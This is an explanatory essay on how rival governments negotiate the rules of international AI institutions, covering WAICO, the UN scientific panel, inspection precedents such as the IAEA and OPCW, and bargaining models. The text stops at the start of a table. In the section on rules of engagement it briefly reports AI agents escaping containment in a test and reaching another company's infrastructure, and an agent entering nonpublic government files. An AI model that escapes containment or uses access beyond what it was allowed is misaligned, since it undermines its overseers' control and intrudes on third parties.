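# How rival powers negotiate the operating rules of international AI institutions

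## What would an international AI body do, and which rules would its members have to agree?

An international AI body is an organisation or looser standing arrangement through which governments deal with artificial intelligence together. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, and a group of states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. Other governments want something stronger. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same week, President Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according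 to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Governments that want an international AI body still have to write its operating rules. These are the rules in its charter and procedures that set its mandate, membership, decision-making, access, conduct in conflict and exit. How hard they are to write depends a good deal on what the body is for.

### Five kinds of body

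Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible functions into four models: a commission that assesses the science, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a partnership that spreads access to advanced systems, and a joint project for safety research. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose products such bodies would deal with. Their standards organisation combines writing rules with checking compliance on members' own soil, and governments treat these two jobs very differently. Separating them, grouping the access partnership with the joint research project, and adding a simple forum for talks gives five kinds of body.

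A forum requires the least agreement among its members. The UN and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown late in 2026, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that it aimed for common principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. The hosts of such a meeting need an agenda and a guest list. A scientific panel requires more agreement, because its members must settle who picks the experts and whether governments may edit what the experts write. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Ho and colleagues expected an AI version to struggle with politicisation and a shortage of research to assess.

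Governments that join a standard-setting body take on duties. Members of the Financial Action Task Force agree to apply common rules against money laundering and undergo peer review. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this arrangement among the possible models for AI. A government that fails the review suffers embarrassment and perhaps worse, but foreign officials do not inspect its laboratories.

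An inspectorate sends people to check on site, and nearly every proposal uses two existing inspectorates as precedents. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Statute entered into force in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear energy and runs safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of its inspectors at 350.

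The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires states that have them to destroy them. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical warfare agents and have since destroyed all of it, finishing with a rocket at a plant in Kentucky in July 2023.

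The fifth kind, a joint project that builds or owns the technology, does not always belong at the top of this ladder. Members of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, do not find it threatening because they give up nothing by taking part. A joint project is more threatening when it would own a technology in place of its members. After the Second World War, the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which nations would have surrendered atomic technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports one explanation for the plan's failure, which is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

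The IAEA, a decade later, received far less power. Its safeguards covered the projects it assisted and anything else a state asked it to cover. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 brought wider duties, but it made comprehensive safeguards mandatory only for its members without nuclear weapons, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency*. The strongest states accepted a strong inspectorate when it mostly inspected others. So the difficulty of reaching agreement seems to depend more on how much power a body has over its members than on what the body is called.

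### Seven matters for a charter

Members have to settle seven matters in a charter, and two rivals could take opposite positions on each in good faith. The IAEA's Statute is a useful comparison because the United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the commission that prepared for the agency's creation during the Cold War.

Members of an international AI body would have to agree on its mandate, which sets out what it is authorised to do and on which subjects. This includes whether it should spread AI or restrain it. The IAEA Statute includes both aims for atomic energy. The agency is to enlarge atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help does not further any military purpose. Nearly seventy years later, members still dispute the balance. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained of the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards",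 which takes up most of the regular budget, while technical cooperation depends on extra contributions. Iran has obvious reasons to want fewer inspections, but the Statute does put promotion first. Speakers at the General Assembly were similarly divided over AI. Global Times quotes Trump promising to "encourage it, not rein it in", while UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a risk framework with independent oversight. President Macron of France wanted every region to have the capacity to audit the models it uses.

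Members would have to agree on who may join and whether a rival can keep a state out. Countries that lead in AI might prefer to admit only those that build frontier models, while other countries will want open membership, since the body's rules would affect their markets even if they didn't belong. Under the IAEA Statute, UN members could join by signing within the first ninety days and then ratifying. Later applicants needed a recommendation from the Board of Governors and a majority vote in the General Conference, where all members sit. To ensure that major powers took part, the drafters required eighteen ratifications before the agency could start, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

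Members would also have to agree whether all states have an equal say in decisions or those with the most technology have more. The Statute again does both. Each member has one vote in the General Conference, but the Board, which runs the agency between conferences, reserves seats for the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". An AI charter could adapt the phrase, but its members would then have to decide whether chips, models or researchers make a country advanced, and each rival would favour the measure on which it does best.

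Access for staff may be the most sensitive of the seven rules. Members must agree where inspectors may go, how much notice they must give, and who escorts them. A government with secrets to protect will want to limit inspectors to the sites it has declared, by appointment and with an escort. If a rival suspects that there is an undeclared site, it will want them to be able to go anywhere on a day's notice. The IAEA Statute grants surprisingly broad access. Inspectors "shall have access at all times to all places and data" that they need for their work, and the host's escorts may not delay them. But the clause applies only to what a state has placed under safeguards, and the agency must consult the state about whom it sends.

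Rules on permitted uses limit what member states may do with AI and with any help the body gives them, whereas the mandate limits the body itself. The IAEA attaches a condition to its own assistance. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and bans a whole class of weapons, but a separate article, which the OPCW lists as "Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention", allows ordinary chemistry. With AI, one government may regard a model that orders spare parts for its army as office software, while its rival may regard the same model as a military system.

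Drafters tend to put off deciding how members must behave during conflict, including whether their duties continue when they fight each other and which sites are off limits. None of the IAEA Statute's 23 articles is devoted to war between members. When attacks hit several countries with nuclear installations in March 2026, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) had to rely on an appeal for restraint and on old conference resolutions, which hold that armed attacks on nuclear facilities should never take place. A government whose computing sits in a few large data centres within missile range would presumably want a ban on striking them, but its enemy might consider them military targets.

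Finally, members must agree how quickly a state may leave and what it keeps. A member can leave the IAEA by written notice once the Statute has been in force for five years, or at any time if it will not accept an amendment, though its obligations under existing project agreements continue. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, but a state can withdraw by giving 90 days' notice and explaining which "extraordinary events" it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. This clause is self-judging, meaning that each state decides for itself whether a rule or an exception applies to it. A country that expects to be ahead in AI next year will prefer a short notice period, while one that expects to trail will want its rival bound for longer.

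### How AI differs from uranium and nerve agent

Anyone who drafts these rules will borrow from the nuclear and chemical texts. Hatz sees value in the comparison even when it shows that a nuclear rule would fail for AI. Critics usually object that AI is too different, and Hatz's review lists their reasons, including that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private actors develop it, and that it moves fast in uncertain directions. Drafters should therefore know which rules each difference affects.

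AI can be copied. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopic ratios and find traces of fissile material, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the capabilities of an AI system offer nothing equivalent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how a detector used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles told one missile type from another by its neutrons. Experts can agree on such a measurement even if they distrust each other's governments.

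A trained model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, its weights. It can be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place, and nobody can recall the weights once they leave the developer's control. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely for much the same reason, because the technology's spread is hard to control. Controlling compute, the physical chips and data centres used to train and run models, would partly address this difficulty, and several works in Hatz's review propose controlling it much as governments control fissile material. But an inspector who counts chips learns how much a state could train and rather little about what a finished model can do.

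AI also has both civilian and military uses. Many technologies do, and in *Dual Use Deception* Vaynman and Volpe ask why some of them still end up under treaties. They scored 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves on two properties: how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but an inspector inside it learns little about tanks or aircraft. Chemistry is a mixed case, with a narrow military role and a huge civilian industry, and firms pressed for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. States almost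 never reached agreements on technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and drones, and Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this group.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, calling it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. It argues partly that nuclear technology was easier to restrict because enrichment levels separate a power station from a bomb. The archives that Vaynman and Volpe quote suggest a less clear separation. In 1968, the year of the NPT, the US State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be the nearest to a bomb. This overlap between civil and military use did not prevent the treaty. AI looks worse than nuclear technology because of how much else an inspector would see. But the forecast about AI comes from a theory of arms control, not from any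 record of AI talks, and it has little bearing on a forum or a scientific panel, which need no access to anyone's code.

Private firms build the leading models, so a government that makes a promise about AI is largely promising what those firms will do. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. This cut off many more people than the order covered. An international rule would add another step, because the international body would have to rely on governments to direct the firms.

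Finally, AI changes within months, faster than members can amend a charter. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members under their own constitutions. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a charter limited the computing power a member may use to train one model. If that rate held, then after five years the same performance would need roughly one three-hundredth of the computing power, and members could train the models the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding it. Any such limit would therefore have to be set in rules that a committee can revise quickly, and the rivals would then fight over control of that committee.

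### Two meanings of "rules of engagement"

In the armed forces, rules of engagement are the orders that set when a unit may use force. For an international AI body, the phrase has two meanings. It can mean the rules that set what the body's staff may do on a member's territory, which rooms they may enter, what they may copy, and when the host may stop them. It can also mean the rules for how members' forces and AI systems must behave towards each other, which is closer to the military meaning.

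This second meaning covers more than weapons. Biometric Update describes a test in July 2026 in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment at OpenAI and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into nonpublic files on a government health-statistics portal, although a later review found that it did not access sensitive personal data. No government is known to have ordered either intrusion. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, the two governments would have wanted a rule on whom to call, how fast the agent's operator must stop it, and whether the US government is responsible for a private company's software.

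Rules about behaviour can work without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may get further by managing how others use AI than by trying to limit what they have, because the effects of an action are easier to observe than the contents of a data centre. They acknowledge that the drawback is learning of a violation only after the damage is done.

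## What have rival governments agreed about AI bodies so far?

By December 2026 the United Nations had a scientific panel on AI and an annual forum for governments, and China had founded a separate organisation, WAICO, to spread AI skills and technology. No government has accepted inspections of its AI under any of them. A group led by European governments has asked for something stronger, but the United States has rejected the idea. Rivals have so far agreed mostly where the duties are light, which is limited evidence of how they would settle harder rules.

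### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The same day, the conference released an action plan that describes AI as an international public good (reproduced in Digital Watch, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In Chinese statements, this phrase usually accompanies a promise to give poorer countries access to the technology. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide.

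Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that the organisation's first task would be to write guidelines on technology and ethics, and that any government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A commentary that CGTN (2025) published a few days after the proposal instead suggested starting with climate modelling, disaster response and agriculture, because these are useful and politically uncontroversial.

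The organisation that emerged a year later is closer to the commentary than to Ma's description. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: to build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it and encourage shared open-source projects; and to support the UN's work on AI and sustainable development. A government deciding whether to join can accept an offer of training much more easily than a rule. The list does not mention guidelines by name, though WAICO could still write some under its broad aim of promoting global governance.

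Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in President Putin's office, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more states followed at the end of the month, bringing the total to 37. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting with a Chinese assistant foreign minister on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and SESEC's list adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

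SESEC lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but not the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom or any European Union country. SESEC also reports a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. The estimate is a poor guide to the organisation's breadth, since China alone has about 1.4 billion of those people, and China, Russia and Brazil have most of the members' land.

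A signature alone does not settle whether a state is bound. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Beijing Daily (2026) printed the decision, a single sentence with no reservation. Guo said that China was the first to ratify, nearly four months after the signing. Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its Foreign Ministry to notify Beijing, Vesti.ru (2026) reported on 18 November. China is the depositary, which means it holds the treaty and receives such notices.

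It is unclear whether WAICO's agreement is in force yet. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, reports that it takes effect on 26 November 2026. But the site gives the same date for the Russian decree that accepted the agreement, and may have confused the two. The published accounts of the agreement do not specify whether it needs a minimum number of ratifications to take effect, as the IAEA's Statute did.

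According to SESEC, WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may admit states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can join, and the organisation is to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

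Neither account includes the clauses that a cautious finance or defence ministry would read first, which would set out how the Council votes, who pays, whether the agreement covers military and security matters, and how a member withdraws. A prospective member also learns rather little from the sovereignty language. Deciding only by consensus, meaning that a text passes only if no member formally objects, would protect a small member's sovereignty quite well, but under majority voting the other members could outvote it, whatever the agreement says about respect. "Any state can join" might mean that a signature is enough, or that the Council must first approve the applicant, as the IAEA's members vote on theirs.

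An organisation that depends on its host for money can find it hard to disagree with that host. China provides WAICO's headquarters. Xi Jinping has also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of them went to the other 37 founding members, each would receive about 27 places a year. That would help a small ministry but would hardly make a country's AI industry dependent on China. Any larger effects are more likely to come from matching suppliers with buyers, since Chinese firms would be among the main suppliers.

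### The UN panel and the Dialogue

The United States and China have each co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI that the other drafted. The General Assembly adopted the American draft, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024, and the Chinese draft, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, in July 2024. Both passed without a vote. Neither resolution is binding, and each country could support the other's without changing its own conduct, but they showed that AI was not too sensitive a subject for the two to cooperate on.

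Governments took longer to build an institution. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the General Assembly promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the two would work, and the Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

The terms seem designed to answer objections. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so no government instructs them. The Secretary-General proposes the names after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, which gives states a say over the list as a whole. No more than two experts may share a nationality or an employer, which stops the United States or China from filling the panel, although choosing on scientific grounds alone might well have favoured both. One co-chair comes from a developed country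 and the other from a developing one. The experts' annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and the resolution limits their work to non-military AI.

The agreement broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the 40 names. 117 states voted in favour, including China, Russia and most of America's allies. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected that the panel itself overreached the UN's mandate, so a different list of experts would probably not have resolved the objection.

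The United States lost the vote, and the panel could go ahead because it depends very little on American cooperation. Its members assess research, much of which is public, and they don't need access to laboratories or data centres. If the United States opposed an inspectorate, the inspectors would have no access to sites in the country where most of the leading developers are based. The vote therefore shows that a majority can create a scientific body over a great power's objection, but it is weak evidence that a majority could do the same for a body with inspectors.

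The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is even looser. The resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027, with the co-chairs to summarise the discussion. Governments can ignore a summary they dislike, but they would have to contest the wording of a negotiated declaration. This probably makes it easier for rivals to attend, but it also means that the Dialogue, under its own terms, cannot produce a rule that any government has accepted.

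Accounts differ on how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. WAICO's own priorities include helping the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. These descriptions are compatible because WAICO can support UN programmes while its own Council, which answers to its members and not to the General Assembly, decides what that support consists of.

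### What each power wants and what it refuses

The United States wants to lead in AI and sell it, and it regards most international rules as a threat to both. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposes exporting American AI, from chips to applications, to allies and partners. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump said much the same to the General Assembly a year later.

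The American position has a serious argument behind it. A rule that slows the leader helps whoever is behind, and a body in which every state has one vote can vote to share a technology that few of its members have built. The position does not rule out all talks, since Washington has agreed to discuss AI with Beijing directly. It has also changed with the administration, so a government negotiating an AI charter with Washington has to allow for the next election. In September 2024, under President Biden, the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use the technology.

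China wants a body that treats AI as a matter of development and gives every state a seat. It objects most strongly to limits on its access to technology. La Verità reports that at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi criticised restrictions on exports of advanced chips and said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. This position serves Chinese interests because the American restrictions mainly target China, but countries that cannot buy or afford the best chips have their own reasons to agree. In its statements on WAICO, China promises safe and controllable AI but does not mention foreign checks on whether Chinese models meet that standard.

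Russia has joined China's organisation but, according to Klerk.ru, also promotes its approach to AI governance in the UN Dialogue, the BRICS group of emerging economies, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and talks with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman has described AI as a further area of cooperation with Beijing, according to Vesti.ru. Russia has been wary of using the Security Council. When the Council held its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the Russian delegate argued that experts should first discuss the subject in specialised forums, perhaps for several years. A state that trails the leaders in AI has a reason to prefer many forums, because no single majority can then settle the rules without it.

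The European Union wants binding rules and has already written some for its own market. Its AI Act sets duties that developers of general-purpose models must meet to sell in Europe. The EU has also signed the convention of the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation that deals with human rights. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024), whereas WAICO's agreement refers to civilisational diversity. A government that Europeans criticise over human rights would be more comfortable with WAICO's wording, and may suspect that the convention's wording excludes it.

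The European Commission went further in September 2026, when it joined 21 national leaders in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the appeal for mandatory testing that Stanciuc reported. The Call is political, so it does not bind its signatories, and it mentions an oversight body only as something for governments to consider. Its main difficulty is that most of the firms the tests would cover are American, and the US president rejected global control of AI in the same week. The signatories could still make testing a condition of selling a model in their own markets. But without American or Chinese consent, they could not test models that developers use only internally, where some of the gravest risks may arise.

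Middle powers have more to lose from being left out when others write the rules than from the rules themselves. Brazil's foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, told the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI could seriously harm democratic systems if a few actors controlled it. According to O Mundo Diplomático, he asked for an inclusive process with proper representation of developing countries and a role for the UN. China signed the summit's final statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to. Brazil later became a founding member of WAICO, which fits Vieira's request for representation better than any body the United States has offered.

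Other middle powers want leading roles of their own. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, which has an AI minister, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to KBC. The Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of mostly Middle Eastern, African and Asian states, has announced the start of negotiations toward an AI treaty. In the statement, carried by The Answer Detroit, the organization's secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, says its members chose "cooperation over fragmentation". These states build few frontier models, so it is unclear how much another treaty among them would reduce fragmentation.

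### Rival blocs or overlapping memberships?

One worry is that these bodies will split into camps, with China and its partners writing one set of rules and Western governments another. SESEC describes WAICO as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which works within the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. SESEC's list of WAICO members includes no OECD countries. SESEC also compares WAICO's pattern with that of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have little AI technology of their own, and does not say whether they will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

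This could happen without anybody voting for it. Suppose a ministry sends its engineers to China for training, then builds its health service on a Chinese open-source model that a WAICO scheme helped it find. When WAICO later proposes a technical standard that fits this model, the ministry will favour it, because any other standard would mean paying to rebuild. Beijing would not need to apply any pressure. American exports of complete AI systems would have the same effect on the countries that bought them.

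The opposing argument, which has some merit, is that states belong to several bodies at once, and shared members can carry rules and information between them. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026. Oman and Pakistan are in both WAICO and the Digital Cooperation Organization, which also includes Cyprus, an EU member. WAICO's Council can admit observers, so governments and organisations could follow its work without joining. In the UN vote of February 2026, most of America's allies voted with China and Russia, which also does not fit well with the picture of two camps.

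But the states with overlapping memberships are not the main rivals. The United States and China sit together at the UN and in other general forums such as the G20, but not in any specialised AI body. Brazil or Serbia can tell GPAI what WAICO is discussing, but neither can bind Washington or Beijing to anything. Belonging to more than one body has also been easy so far, because these bodies require so little of their members. A state can attend a training course in Shanghai and a workshop in Paris in the same month without anyone objecting.

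The claim that rival blocs have already formed seems too strong on current evidence, and the hope that shared members will link them is untested. Serbia may provide an early test. It is a candidate for EU membership and must adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before it can join. Serbia can easily remain in WAICO as long as the organization offers only training and contacts. If WAICO adopted binding standards that contradicted the Act, Serbia would have to get them changed, obtain an exemption or leave. How it could do any of these would depend on WAICO's voting and withdrawal clauses.

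## Why is it hard for rivals to agree rules that would benefit both?

Governments have accepted light duties on AI but no inspections, perhaps because they want different things. But governments can also fail to agree on rules that would benefit both sides. Political scientists have identified several reasons for this, which concern bargaining over terms, the secrets inspectors may learn, and how closely a technology's military and civilian uses are mixed.

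### Patient rivals keep their deals but take longer to make them

Suppose two rival states deal with each other over many rounds. If both keep an agreement, each gains 3 per round. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gains 5 in that round, but the agreement then collapses and each side gets 1 per round from then on. These numbers are illustrative.

Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how much it values the future, which its discount factor, d, measures. At a factor of 0.9, a gain in the next round counts for 90% of the same gain now, and a gain two rounds away counts for 81%. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating now is worth 5, followed by 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the deal is at least as good if d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Slow detection makes cheating more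 attractive, because the cheat collects 5 in every round until the victim notices. At a factor of 0.9, keeping the deal is still better than cheating if the victim takes up to six rounds to notice, but not if it takes seven.

Theorists concluded from games like this that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that this left out an earlier step, in which rivals have to agree on one of the many possible versions of a treaty. The patience that makes a deal enforceable also gives each side a reason to hold out for the version it prefers.

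In the same game, suppose one side could get 3.5 per round instead of 3 by refusing to sign until the other gives way, but gets only 1 per round while it waits. If its discount factor is d, waiting n rounds is worthwhile when 1 + 2.5dⁿ is at least 3, so dⁿ must be at least 0.8. At a factor of 0.9, the better terms justify two rounds of delay (0.81) but not three (0.73). At 0.99, they justify up to 22 rounds. At 0.6, they don't justify even one, so the government signs at once, and it also keeps the deal because its factor is above the 0.5 needed for compliance. If the extra 0.5 per round comes out of the rival's share, the rival gets 2.5 and will comply only if its own factor is at least 0.625. Lopsided terms are therefore harder to enforce, as Fearon also found for two equally powerful states.

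This arithmetic assumes that the other side will give way on a known date. In Fearon's model neither side knows when the other will concede, and both hold out at a cost. Let x and y be the values to one state of its better and worse deal on a scale from 0 to 1, c₁ and c₂ the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r the rate at which they discount the future, so that a low r means patience. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

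(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

As the discount rate r approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10% a year, and winning the dispute is worth a fifth more than losing it. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. The formula gives an average delay of one year, or ten years if they discount by only 1%.

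The evidence for this is historical, and Fearon said he lacked space for an extensive test. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community missed three deadlines set by Congress while each waited for the other to concede on farm subsidies. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly, but he expected waiting to bring better terms.

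The model's main weakness is that it allows only two possible deals. In the standard models, states agree immediately if they can choose any compromise between the two and each knows how much the other would lose without a deal. They can still delay when they are unsure of each other's losses, because holding out is a way for a state to prove that it can endure going without a deal. Washington and Beijing are probably in this position on AI, since neither can know how much the other thinks it would lose.

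For an AI charter, the result suggests that rivals will fight hardest over the rules they expect to last. They have less reason to hold out over a limit on computing power that lapses after two years than over a voting formula that may last for fifty. In larger groups, a state that holds out also risks exclusion, because the others can sign without it. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany threatened to form their own free-trade area when negotiations with Britain stalled. Such a threat works only if the others can do without the state they are threatening. It might move a middle power, but an AI inspectorate without the United States or China would miss much of what its members wanted to inspect.

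Fearon also expected states to sign vague texts, or not bargain seriously at all, when they saw no way to check compliance. The AI agreements reached so far fit this prediction, but they would look much the same if governments did not want stricter rules.

### Inspectors may learn too much

A state suspected of cheating could prove its innocence by allowing inspections, so Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why fear of cheating should prevent agreements at all. Failing to agree is expensive. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of global GDP.

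In their model, a host might arm and a rival might check on it. In each round the rival offers terms. The host decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept, and can then try to arm in secret. The attempt costs money and may fail, and the rival is more likely to detect it if the host has admitted monitors. At any point the rival can give up on the deal and attack, or start building its own weapons.

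A deal has to pass two tests. Monitoring must be good enough that the host does better by complying, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what the host stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates compared with no deal, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the host's gain from being newly armed (W) rather than punished (V), minus the cost of arming (k). δ is the discount factor. For a given temptation, the condition sets a minimum value of τ.

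Coe and Vaynman call the other test the security requirement. Monitoring must not reveal so much about the host's defences that the rival would rather attack, or win an arms race, than keep the deal. This sets a maximum value of τ. If spies and satellites alone reach the minimum, the two sides need no inspectors. Otherwise a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose a host will comply only if it faces at least a 70% chance of being caught cheating, but any access that raises the chance above 50% would expose its air defences. The two governments will not agree on inspections even if both want the deal. If they found a way to raise the chance to 80% without exposing the air defences, they could agree on any level from 70% to 80%.

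In this model, if inspections carried no security risk, the rivals could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could admit more inspectors until cheating had no chance of success. This assumes that inspectors with full access can tell whether the host is cheating, which is more doubtful for AI models than for missiles.

In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons,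 and the United States invaded in 2003.

States may also resist inspections to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors might find some stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level", and ministers worried that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead provided for narrower access and the missile detector described earlier.

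The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how often the trade-off prevents agreement, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety. The archives are better evidence, since they record officials worrying about this trade-off.

Coe and Vaynman accept that, in principle, a trusted third party such as an international inspectorate could protect a state's secrets by telling members only whether the state has complied. But the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. The usual practical answer is managed access, which restricts what inspectors can see.

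### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe found, across 24 technologies, that the trade-off is worse for some than for others. To judge how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, they look at a technology's physical features, whether producers make the two versions differently, where and how states deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. To judge breadth of use, they look at how many tasks the technology serves and how cheap it is to adopt.

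| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
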